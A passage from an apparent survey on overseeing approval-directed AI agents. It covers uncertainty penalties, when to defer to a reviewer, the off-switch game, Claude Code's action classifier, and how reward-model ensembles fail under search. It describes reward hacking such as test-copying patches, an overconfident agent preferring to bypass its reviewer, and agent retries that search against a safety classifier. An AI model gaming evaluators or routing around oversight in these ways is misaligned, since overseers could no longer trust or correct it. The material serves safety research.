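However, the experiment made the trap easy to detect. Singha used three simulated annotators and programmed one to rate the trap cautiously, one to like it moderately and one to give it highly variable ratings, so they disagreed strongly at exactly the place the agent needed to avoid. Even with the discount, the agent's average true return was −4.0, better than the ordinary agent's −19.8 but still a loss. On a larger grid, its average reward was 1.23, compared with about 166 for a standard method. Much of that gap came from rewards in the traps, so the low figure is partly intended, but it doesn't show that the agent did the task well. The paper also gives two very different counts of the agent's trap visits on that grid, 10 and 274.

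Another problem with division is that the agent's choice can depend on where the rating scale has its zero, which doesn't happen with subtraction. With $\lambda a=1$ and no annotator disagreement, the plain fix has a discounted value of $6.6/1.89=3.5$ and the neat patch $6.0/2.73=2.2$. If the same ratings run from −10 to 0, the values become $-3.4/1.89=-1.8$ and $-4.0/2.73=-1.5$, and the agent chooses the neat patch. Dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so uncertainty improves the score. Singha's guarantee that more uncertainty lowers the score holds only when the estimate is positive. Approval models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so a designer would have to choose one before using this method.

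### What pessimism gives up

A cautious agent rejects some unfamiliar actions that the overseer would have approved. Suppose a third patch replaces the month-length code with a call to a well-tested calendar library. It scores 10, but few patches in the training data did anything similar, so its error variance is 5. Its posterior mean is 7.2, higher than the plain fix's 6.6. But with $\beta=1$ its penalized value is 6.1, so the agent submits the plain fix. If the posterior is accurate, the penalty lowers expected approval by about 0.6 points in cases like this.

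Yu and colleagues similarly criticize earlier methods that keep the whole distribution of selected responses close to the language model's usual output. These methods penalize unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, and so exclude some that are better. Their own penalty is calculated for each response separately, but it also rises with unfamiliarity and would penalize a sound library call that was not in the small network's training data.

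The worst-member rule can sacrifice even more value. In his 2021 post, Armstrong considers taking the minimum over all candidate value functions instead of their average. If one necessary variable has already gone negative and may be beyond repair, the agent will give up almost everything else of value for a tiny chance of restoring it. The rule also treats every variable as necessary, even when only one of an enormous number is. Armstrong argues that any good reason for taking the minimum is information about possible losses, and that designers could include this information in the average so that the agent can weigh it against other benefits.

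A commenter replied that worst-case reasoning may be the right way to plan when a driver must cross ground where an opponent has placed landmines and can't predict where they are. Searching for actions that an approval model scores highly has a similar effect, even without an opponent, because the search selects the errors that raise scores most. A correct posterior would already allow for this, as in the example with 100 candidates. The case for pessimism is therefore that the posterior is probably wrong somewhere, and that a hard search will tend to find the actions where it is too favourable.

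If the overseer's ratings already mark down risky actions, as Christiano advised, expected approval already accounts for ordinary risk, and a large variance penalty counts that risk twice. Once the uncertainty estimates have passed a check against careful ratings, the designer needs only a small penalty for familiar kinds of action, and a larger one where the search has gone beyond the checked cases. The library patch is beyond those cases. While the agent keeps submitting the plain fix instead, it gets no ratings of library patches, so its uncertainty about them doesn't fall.

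## Deciding when to ask or defer

An agent that can get a careful review before it acts doesn't have to give up on the library patch. But it needs a rule for when to ask, because reviews take time and most patches don't need one. A review is useful only if its result could change which patch the agent submits, which makes it possible to calculate the review's value.

### What a review is worth

Let $y$ be the reviewer's answer and $c$ the cost of asking, in the same units as the ratings. The agent should ask when

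$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[V_a\mid D,y]\Big]-\max_a\,m(a)>c$$

The first term is the expected approval of what the agent would choose after getting the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the expected approval of what it would choose now. The difference is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer. It is zero when no answer would change the choice.

In the February example, the plain fix has a posterior mean of 6.6, and the neat patch has a mean of 6.0 and a variance of 3. Without a review, the agent submits the plain fix. If a review reveals the neat patch's idealized approval exactly, the agent switches when the result is above 6.6 and gains the difference. For a normal posterior, the expected gain is

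$$G=\sigma\,\varphi(d/\sigma)-d\,\Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two means, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the patch under review, $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. Here $d=0.6$ and $\sigma=\sqrt3\approx1.73$, so

$$G=1.73\times0.376-0.6\times0.365=0.65-0.22=0.43$$

Now take the agent that wrongly assumed an error variance of 1, and so gives the neat patch a mean of 8.2 and a variance of 0.8. It plans to submit the neat patch, and a review would help only by showing that the patch deserves less than 6.6. With $d=1.6$ and $\sigma=0.89$, the same formula gives

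$$G=0.894\times0.0806-1.6\times0.0368=0.072-0.059=0.013$$

If a review carries a penalty of 0.1 points, the first agent asks for one and the second does not, even though the second would gain more from it. If the first agent's posterior is correct, the second is about to submit a patch worth 6.0 on average, and a review would raise expected approval to 7.03, a gain of 1.03 points. The second agent estimates that gain at only 0.013 points. Because it underestimates the error variance, it overestimates the patch's rating and underestimates the value of a review.

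The value of asking also depends on who answers. If the careful reviewer's verdict has an error variance of 1, the review is worth 0.35 instead of 0.43. Another quick rating, with an error variance of 12, is worth about 0.10 if its error is independent of the first rater's, and nothing if both raters like the patch for the same bad reason.

Asking for a review can also recover expected approval that a pessimistic agent gives up. The library patch has a posterior mean of 7.2 and a variance of 2.2, but the pessimistic agent submits the plain fix instead. An exact review of the library patch is worth 0.94 points to that agent, because it would then submit the patch whenever the verdict was above 6.6. The designer still has to express the reviewer's time in rating points, for instance by asking how much worse a patch the overseer would accept to avoid an hour's review.

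### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, derived the same quantity while studying whether a robot would let a person turn it off. Their robot has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the human, it can switch itself off, or it can announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. The action has a utility $U$ to the human, which the robot doesn't know, and being off has a utility of zero. If the human allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive, the robot's incentive to wait is

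$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

To apply this to the patches, let $U$ be the neat patch's idealized approval minus 6.6, and let "off" mean applying the plain fix instead. Then $U$ has mean −0.6 and variance 3, and $\Delta$ is 0.43. For the agent with the wrong error variance, $\Delta$ is 0.013. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their result is exactly analogous to the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative.

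The robot therefore accepts correction because it expects to learn something from the human's decision. It gains nothing from waiting if it is certain about $U$, and if it is overconfident, it gains so little that a small penalty for delay would cancel the incentive. The model includes no such penalty, but with one of 0.02 points, the agent with the wrong error variance would rather bypass the reviewer.

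The designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when the variance of its belief matched that of the correct posterior. More variance strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the overseer errs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the human make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. The human allows the action with probability $\pi(U)=1/(1+e^{-U/\eta})$, where a larger $\eta$ means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive becomes

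$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, which measures how closely the human's decision follows $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The table applies the formula to the neat patch.

| Error level $\eta$ | Chance the reviewer allows a patch 2 points worse than the plain fix | Value of letting the reviewer decide |
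|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 34% | −0.04 |

In the last row, the agent would do better to submit the plain fix without involving the reviewer. The paper's example is a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Later papers differ on how to model people who make mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls it counterintuitive that an earlier reformulation represented an irrational human as one who minimizes utility.

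Deferring can have negative value only because the reviewer's decision is final. An agent that queries the reviewer but keeps the choice can discount an unreliable answer, so asking never lowers its expected value, apart from the time and effort involved. But the agent can discount answers correctly only if its model of the reviewer's errors is accurate. If that model wrongly treats objections to values copied from the test as reviewer errors, the agent will submit the neat patch despite the objection. Deferring protects against this fault because the agent can't override the reviewer. A designer who trusts the reviewer more than the agent's model of the reviewer should therefore make the answer binding for consequential actions, even when the agent calculates that deferring is slightly worse. The agent's own incentive to defer may also weaken as it learns from the answers, which is a separate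 problem.

### A fixed threshold

The value formula requires a posterior for every leading candidate. Many systems use a simpler rule and ask for a review whenever an uncertainty estimate exceeds a fixed number. This rule doesn't account for how close the decision is. If the neat patch had a posterior mean of 2 instead of 6 and the same variance of 3, a review would be worth only 0.002 points, since almost no verdict could raise it above the plain fix. A system with a variance threshold would still request a review in both cases or in neither. The rule also doesn't account for the stakes, unless the designer sets a different threshold for each kind of action.

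Even so, Xu and colleagues found that a simple threshold can direct a limited number of queries to pairs of responses where they are useful. They used an SNGP model, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. When its uncertainty about a pair was above the threshold, they sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. Otherwise they kept the SNGP model's preference. For comparison, they sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of pairs chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

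| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| | 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| | 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

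On RewardBench, sending the small model's most uncertain 9.2% of pairs to the judge achieved 38% of the improvement from using the judge for every pair. On RM-Bench, sending 10.7% achieved only 18%, so uncertainty was a weaker guide to which pairs needed the judge. This was clearest on the hard part of RM-Bench, where attractive style hides errors. Accuracy there rose from 44.9% to 65.3% when 44.1% of all pairs went to the judge, still well below the judge's own 78.9%, because many of the small model's mistakes were on pairs where its uncertainty was fairly low.

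The judge was no better than the small model on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, where it scored 95.5% and the small model 95.8%. Sending 42.5% of the benchmark's pairs to the judge raised the chat score to 98.3%, higher than either achieved alone, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. Calling the judge only on uncertain pairs saved less time than it would if all pairs took equally long, because uncertain pairs took the judge longer. Evaluating RewardBench took 107 seconds with no calls, 245 when the judge decided the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs, 208 when it decided the same number chosen at random, and 1,113 when it decided every pair.

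Xu and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on feedback from the combined system. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's, and MT-Bench scores answers out of 10.

| Feedback in training | Share sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
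| Before training | – | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| Small model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Most uncertain pairs | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Sending the uncertain pairs to the judge gave better win rates, but by small margins. Differences of a point or two could be noise, because sending 6.4% of pairs at random gave a lower Arena-Hard score than using the small model alone, even though the judge was much more accurate overall. The benchmark results are stronger evidence than these win rates.

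Neither set of results measures gaming, because the benchmarks contain fixed pairs rather than options selected by a search, and the win rates come from judge models whose preferences may match those in the training feedback. The study shows that an agent can use uncertainty to decide which comparisons to send to a better evaluator, but not that doing so leads it to choose fewer actions that its overseer would reject on reflection.

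### A threshold with a stated error rate

An overseer can't interpret a threshold such as 1.4 on the SNGP scale and would rather specify how often the agent may be wrong when it doesn't ask. The designer can find a threshold that meets this limit by using pairs of actions that careful raters have already judged.

For each candidate threshold, the designer counts how often the careful verdict reverses the model's preference on pairs where the agent would not have asked. To claim with 95% confidence that the true reversal rate is below 5%, the designer needs 59 such pairs with no reversals, 93 with one or 124 with two. It is safer to start with a strict threshold that still leaves enough pairs to pass, loosen it in steps fixed in advance, and keep the last threshold that passes before the first failure. Trying many thresholds and picking the best would make it more likely that the chosen one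 passed by luck.

The same method works for a chain of evaluators, in which a small model passes its uncertain cases to a stronger judge, and the judge passes the cases it is still unsure about to a person. The designer has to calibrate the judge's threshold on the cases it receives from the small model, because these are harder than average.

Conformal prediction, which Pan and colleagues used to calibrate ranges of ratings, leads to a similar rule. If the designer fits the ranges to careful ratings, the agent can ask whenever the ranges for its two best candidates overlap. If each range contains the careful rating 90% of the time, the agent would rank at most 20% of all pairs wrongly without asking. The error rate could be higher among only the pairs that it decides by itself.

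As with the earlier calibration checks, these guarantees hold only if the rated pairs come from the agent's own search. They also cover only how often errors occur, regardless of how serious they are. A 5% error rate might be fine for variable names but not for commands that delete data. The value formula does account for the size of the loss.

### Disagreement among plausible models

Another approach is to keep several complete explanations of the evidence and defer when they imply different actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent of this kind. The agent has a posterior over a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from any sequence of actions. At each step, it selects the most probable models until they cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%.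 It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

This worst-case rule discourages exploration, so the agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random positive margin. It also defers if every available plan has a worst-case value of zero.

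Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model, and $c_E$ is the prior probability of a certain twin of it, relative to the true model's.

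The theorem works because of the twin, a model that matches the true world exactly until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Suppose $E$ is the deletion of a customer's database. As long as no database has been deleted, the two models predict the same observations, so no evidence can lower the twin's probability relative to the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin always stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that deletes the database then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers, even if nobody has told it that deletion is bad or described deletion to it.

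The proof requires the agent's models to include the true world, the true mentor and the twin. The theorem ensures this by including every model up to some level of computational complexity, but that set is far too large to compute with. The bound can also require extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu)$ were one in a million and $c_E$ one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee would require the agent to consider models that hold all but one part in a hundred billion of its belief. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor would first choose the actions for a period, which would greatly raise the probability of the true model.

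The theorem is attractive for an approval-directed agent because it holds whatever the reward measures. An agent rewarded with quick approval would still avoid unprecedented disasters. But the theorem does not protect against a fault that has already occurred. If the agent's history contains patches that copied a value from the test, and raters liked them, the agent has a strong incentive to write more.

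Cohen and Hutter also give a reason to prefer a mentor who acts over one who only inspects. A mentor may not recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even though they would never have taken those actions themselves. For instance, a hurried reviewer might approve the neat patch that lacks the leap-year rule, but would probably include the rule if asked to write the fix.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop the reward and have the agent imitate a demonstrator. The imitator keeps the most probable models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to hand over. Suppose three models of a programmer give these probabilities:

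| Model | Plain fix | Neat patch | Library call |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lowest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The imitator has a 0.8 probability of picking one of the three actions itself and a 0.2 probability of asking the programmer to choose. If one of the three models describes the programmer correctly, the imitator is never more likely to take any given action on its own than the programmer would be.

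In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients and started with about half a million models of the human agent it was replacing. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it handed over to the human about 487 times per run, or 1.5% of steps, and lost no clients. The theorem doesn't come close to explaining this low rate. It limits the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities, and with the example's settings that limit is above $10^{40}$. Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses are that the true demonstrator has to be among the models and that the designer has to choose well how many models to take seriously.

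An ensemble of approval models is a crude version of this method. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which an imitator deferred when the models in an ensemble disagreed enough. In others, the imitator started asking when its estimated error rose above one threshold and stopped only when the error fell below a lower one. With two thresholds, the imitator asks more questions in total but groups them together, which people may find easier to answer. All these schemes can still miss an error that the models share.

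### Errors that nobody can undo

Most learning theory lets an agent learn from its mistakes, which is no help if the first mistake is fatal. Without outside information, an agent can't tell whether an untried action could lead to lasting success or lasting ruin. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor and ask how few queries are enough. They show that, in the worst case, an agent that becomes self-sufficient is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where catastrophes don't occur, then both the total extra risk and the rate of queries can approach zero as the number of steps grows.

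*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this from avoiding disaster to earning high reward. At each step, the agent works out what an ordinary learning algorithm would do, then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the present one, the agent acts. Otherwise, it asks and does what the mentor would do. A familiar setting is therefore not enough for the agent to take an unusual action without asking, because the mentor must have chosen that same action in a similar situation.

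The proof rests on an assumption called local generalization, which says that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $s$, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ limits how quickly safety can change with distance. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it needs a measure of distance that reflects the differences that matter. If the measure places a program that must handle only 2024 very close to one that must handle every year, the agent will reuse the wrong fix without asking. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a simple measure can fail in this way. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots above 3 mm on an X-ray, a good measure would have to place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart.

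The bound on the number of queries also grows quickly with the number of features $n$ that describe a situation. Over $T$ steps, the agent makes at most on the order of $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ queries. Leaving out constants, a million steps allow 100,000 queries with two features and about 530,000 with ten. Language model embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so the bound would permit a query at almost every step. The theorem shows that safe self-sufficiency is possible in principle, but the agent can only be expected to do about as well as its mentor.

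### A coding agent that decides what to refer

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user before running most commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Auto mode became the default for several subscription plans on 14 August 2026 (Vonk, *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

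The classifier estimates whether an action is dangerous or unauthorized, not how uncertain a careful verdict would be, but it involves the same trade-off between missed errors and needless interruptions. gu-log (2026), a website that summarizes Anthropic's tests, gives these error rates for the classifier's first stage and for both stages together.

| Test | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
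| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most needless blocks but lets through more actions that should have been stopped. If one action in a thousand is overeager, using the first stage alone would be better only if missing an overeager action did more harm than about 780 needless blocks. That is plausible for deleting a production database but not for most of what a coding agent does, which is a reason to use different thresholds for different actions. The 17% figure is also imprecise because, with 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

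When the classifier blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, la modalità auto ora è predefinita su Pro e Max*. The block rates above therefore don't measure how often the user is asked. Retrying also gives the agent several chances to find an action that the classifier accepts, which is a mild form of search against the classifier.

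TecnoAndroid also reports a controlled test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company. The 1,053 participants caught only 13.6% of deliberately dangerous commands, and fewer as sessions went on, while the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and people may be more careful with their own files than in a test. Still, if the figure is roughly right, a routine request for approval prevents about a seventh of the harm a perfect reviewer would.

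The fall over the session means that each question makes the overseer less attentive to the next. The value formula omits this effect when it is applied to one query at a time, but a designer can include it by raising $c$ with the number of recent queries. The form of the question may matter as well. Vonk reports that users approved 97% of permission requests by August but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. Users often reject a plan out of preference rather than because it is dangerous, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but they do suggest that people exercise more judgment over a few substantial questions than over many small ones.

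## When the model is confidently wrong

Pessimism and queries protect the overseer only if the uncertainty estimate is higher for actions that game the approval model. In the February example, the agent that assumed an error variance of 1 for the neat patch submitted it despite the variance penalty and calculated that a review would have almost no value. The designer had set that variance too low. An ensemble can produce the same underestimate if its models share the raters' bias toward neat patches.

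### How search finds shared errors

Suppose every 10,000 candidate patches include 100 bad ones that only one model in the ensemble scores far too high, and 10 bad ones that all the models score too high. A rule that penalizes disagreement lowers the scores of the 100 but not those of the 10. Those 10 still have high scores and low reported uncertainty, so an agent that searches for that combination will favour them.

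Such a failure becomes more likely as the agent compares more candidates. An agent that picks a patch at random has a 0.1% chance of picking one of the 10. If such a patch wins whenever it appears, an agent that compares 100 candidates submits one 9.5% of the time, and an agent that compares 1,000 submits one 63% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes this effect for training and prompt revision as well as for selection.

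### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of an ensemble's error survives averaging. They write the score that model $j$ gives action $a$ as

$$r_j(a)=q(a)+b_j+e_j(a)$$

where $q$ is the true quality (here, idealized approval), $b_j$ is an offset that is the same for every action in a given situation, and $e_j$ is an error that varies between actions. Let $J$ be the number of models, since $K$ will now count candidates. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, the error of the mean score has variance

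$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

$J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent models that would do as well as the correlated ones. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, independent models. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only $1/0.6$, or about 1.7.

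Disagreement, the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean, depends on the other part of the error. If the models have no separate offsets, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

The two quantities always add up to $\sigma^2$. The table gives them for five models with $\sigma^2=1$.

| Error correlation | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Worth in independent models |
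|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

For a fixed amount of error per model, the models in an ensemble disagree least when their average is least reliable. In practice the amount of error varies. Unfamiliar actions tend to increase both the error specific to each model and the error the models share, which may be why Gleave and Irving found a weak positive correlation between disagreement and error.

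Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the same scores can recover the shared part of the models' errors. If we add any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the candidates to the quality $q$, and subtract it from every model's error, every score stays the same. Five scores of 9 for the neat patch are therefore as consistent with a good patch as with one that every model overrates. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about inferring a person's preferences from behaviour. To tell the two cases apart, the designer needs a reference from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the shared errors behave.

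### How the error grows with the number of candidates

Search turns this leftover variance into a bad choice. Suppose the agent draws $K$ candidates and takes the one with the highest mean score. The error in that score can't exceed the largest error among the $K$ candidates. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, with variance parameter $v$, then for any $\lambda>0$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k\le K}\bar e_k\Big]\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

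The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}-\text{quality of the chosen action}\big]\le\bar b+\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average offset. The offset inflates the score but can't change the choice. The chosen action is worse than the best candidate by at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, because a worse action can win only if its error exceeds the better action's by at least the gap in quality. The next table gives the bound on overstatement, without the offset, for models whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 point.

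| Evaluator | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Five models, correlation 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Five independent models | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The square root of the logarithm grows slowly, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the bound by only 41%. But the assumption about tails probably doesn't hold for the failures that matter most. Suppose all the models overrate one patch in a thousand by 5 points and judge every other patch correctly. The variance of the error is then only 0.025, so the formula gives 0.6 points for 1,000 candidates, while the expected largest error is about 3.2, five times as much. Afrin and Shihab warn that a measured variance can be far too optimistic when errors are heavy-tailed. Their bounds also cover a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors stay equally well behaved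 at every step, and they don't cover training in which the agent and its errors change together.

### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured these quantities with a panel of reward models from three families, using a fourth family's reward model as the reference for quality. For each of 200 test prompts, they generated 32 responses with a small language model and selected the one with the highest mean score across the panel. The scores are on a standardized scale.

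| Response generator | Models in the panel | Worth in independent models | Overstatement of the chosen response | Loss against the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The four models were worth about one and a half independent ones. They reduced the overstatement by a third or more, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10% to 16%. An ensemble can thus make scores look much less inflated without choosing much better. The figure of one and a half is uncertain because the reference was another learned model. Noise in the reference looks exactly like an error shared by all four models, which makes them seem less independent than they are. If the reference shares the models' errors, it hides those errors and makes the models seem more independent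 than they are.

In a second audit, Afrin and Shihab avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers. They tried all 31 possible panels drawn from five reward models, on 120 test problems with 32 candidate solutions each. The full panel chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Choosing by the panel's mean score gave a correct answer on only 10% of problems, although about 37% had a correct candidate. The worst-member rule and a penalty for disagreement both reached 10.8%, a difference well within sampling noise. The generator solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so the test had little power to separate the rules, but it provides no evidence that cautious scoring alone makes up for errors the models share.

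### Ensembles that differ from pretraining onwards

An older experiment helps explain where shared errors come from. For the 2023 paper *Helping or Herding?*, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, so they could compare ensembles built from the same pretrained model with ensembles built from different ones.

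The experiments used three tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and news summaries that had to agree with the article. On ordinary held-out data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed more on the responses that selection favoured. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models with the same pretraining gave those picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Shared pretraining had therefore left the models with some of the same mistakes, which led them to overrate some of the same summaries.

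The researchers also scored the chosen responses with a larger reward model. For the largest reward models and the mean score, the table gives the percentage of prompts on which this larger model scored the chosen response above one from the original language model.

| Evaluator | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five with shared pretraining | 87.3 | 80.5 |
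| Five with separate pretraining | 90.0 | 81.6 |

The mean usually did as well as the cautious rules or better. With separate pretraining, the worst-member rule reached 88.3% on summaries. Coste and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the cautious rules, but they used synthetic labels, whereas the labels here came from people.

Reinforcement learning optimized harder against the reward models. With the smallest ones, loosening the limit on how far training could move the summarizer lowered true quality, as measured by the larger reward model, from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single model and from −0.34 to −0.82 for the separately pretrained ensemble. The ensemble reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. A language model that had never seen the preference data found more reward hacking than the larger reward model did, so evaluators trained on the same ratings as the ensemble evidently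 missed some of its errors.

Every member of the ensemble shared five failures. In dialogue, answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% under the ensemble. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. The news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them easier to keep factually consistent. The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

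Only some of these failures started with the raters. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated those preferences. But lists were equally common in the responses people preferred and the ones they rejected, so the reward models seem to have acquired their preference for lists some other way. In the equation $S=V+(Q-V)+(S-Q)$, both the rater's error, $Q-V$, and the model's error, $S-Q$, can be shared across models, but separate pretraining can reduce only the model's error.

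### Different companies, similar mistakes

Models built by different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits their independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. A model acting as judge also overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

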